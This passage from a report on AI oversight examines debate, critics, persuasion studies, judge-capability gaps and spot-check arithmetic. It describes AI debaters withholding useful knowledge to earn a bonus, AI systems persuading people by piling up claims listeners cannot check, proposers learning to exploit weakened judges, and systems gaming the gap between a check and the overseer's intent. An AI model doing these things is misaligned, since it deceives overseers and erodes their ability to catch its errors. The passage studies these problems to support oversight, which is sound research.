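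Debaters may also keep useful knowledge to themselves. Young considers a case in which the best answer needs contributions from both debaters, but each earns a bonus for defending its own position. If the joint answer would score 0.9 and their separate efforts 0.6, any bonus above 0.3 makes them stop cooperating.

### Better persuaders and better critics

A more capable system may also be better at making a wrong answer sound right. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people tried to change strangers' views on policy. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did. In a separate experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers.

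Listeners could hardly tell whether the claims they read were accurate. The share of false claims in a conversation had a correlation of only 0.05 with whether listeners thought the other side had made things up. The total number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

The AI systems lost their advantage when they had to write messages of human length at human speed. They then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against them. Kenton and colleagues set a similar limit on their critics. An overseer can do the same, and will also have fewer claims to check.

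These conversations are closer to consultancy than to debate, because nobody argued for the other side. The listeners were also giving their opinions on policy, whereas a judge has to decide whether an answer is correct. The study therefore gives reason not to rely on how convincing an argument feels, but it does not show how well a judge would do with access to evidence and someone arguing the other side. It also compares AI systems with people, so it does not show how quickly models become more persuasive as they become more capable.

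Elasky and colleagues cite earlier evidence that larger models are better critics, although larger models' answers are also harder to criticize. If the same model plays proposer and critic, the critic may keep up with the proposer as the model improves. The judge does not improve, so the critic has to reduce the dispute to something the judge can still check.

Elasky and colleagues tested one pair whose results suggest that this can work across a large difference in skill. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the logic puzzles alone and Gemini 3 Flash only 12.5%, yet Gemini 3 Flash was a much better judge with a critic than in consultancy. If we treat each puzzle as an opponent of the same strength, the difference in solve rates is about 430 Elo points. The same rough calculation gives only 65 to 95 points for the three pairs that worked on programming problems. The puzzles may be unusually favourable,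 though, because a judge can test a proposed rule on the worked examples.

### Similar models and modest gaps

Nearly all of these experiments pair models with modest differences in general ability, and the judge is often a smaller or slightly older model from the same family as the system it checks. None of them tests a gap nearly as large as the one between a person and a system that outperforms every human expert. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the debaters had a text the judge could not read, and the paper warns that its results may not carry over to larger gaps in knowledge or to differences in reasoning skill.

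Weak models may also be poor stand-ins for human judges, since *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found that people and the smallest model judge responded differently to debate.

It is also unclear whether judges fail because the system is far ahead of them or because they are not good enough at judging. If the size of the gap matters more, a fixed judge will become less reliable as systems improve, but if the judge's own ability matters more, a good judge might stay reliable for much longer. To test this, Wang compared pairs with similar gaps but different judges. However, the judges in the main experiments were one to 16 times the size of the models they judged, so the results provide little evidence about judges that are far behind. Kenton and colleagues found that a proposer learned to exploit a judge faster when the judge was deliberately weakened.

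### What each source of advantage depends on

The experiments and theory give some reason to expect certain advantages to outlast others. The table lists the four sources and splits checking into exact checks and judgments based on reading.

| Source of the advantage | What it depends on | If the system becomes far more capable |
|---|---|---|
| Exact check, such as multiplying two factors | A sound check that tests the right thing | Should last |
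| Judgment from reading an answer | The judge's own reasoning | Likely to weaken |
| Independent information, such as the date of a lease | Correct information that settles the question | Should last |
| Critic or opponent | A critic that finds the error and a judge that can confirm it | Lasts if the dispute ends in an exact check or a known fact |
| Spot checks | Unpredictable selection and correct verdicts on the items checked | Lasts only as long as those verdicts stay correct |

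An exact check does not weaken as the system it checks becomes more capable, so a proof checker can assess work far beyond its own abilities. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) likewise notes that AI systems benefit most from verification when they add outside evidence, tools or formal checks. A stronger system may still exploit the difference between what a check tests and what the overseer wants, especially when the check is only a few unit tests.

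An advantage based on knowing a fact can last just as well. The tenant can reject a wrong lease date however capable the model is, even if the model could also give the right one. An advantage based on test questions with known answers is less likely to last, because a more capable system may recognize the questions, and there are no answer keys for harder problems that nobody can solve.

A critic can pass these advantages to the judge but cannot always create them. When a dispute has no single line or fact for the judge to confirm, as with a research plan, the judge must rely on general reasoning, where a much more capable system has the greatest advantage.

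Random sampling works the same way for any system, but a better system makes errors less often, so the overseer needs more checks to find one. For a 95% chance of finding at least one error, the overseer needs 59 checks at an error rate of 5%, 598 at 0.5%, and 2,995 at 0.1%. If the remaining errors are also harder to recognize, the overseer needs still more checks.

An overseer can sometimes replace a fragile advantage with a more durable one by asking for the work in a different form, such as a formal proof instead of an explanation, or an exact quotation instead of a paraphrase. The system then has to do more of the work, and the overseer relies less on its own reasoning.
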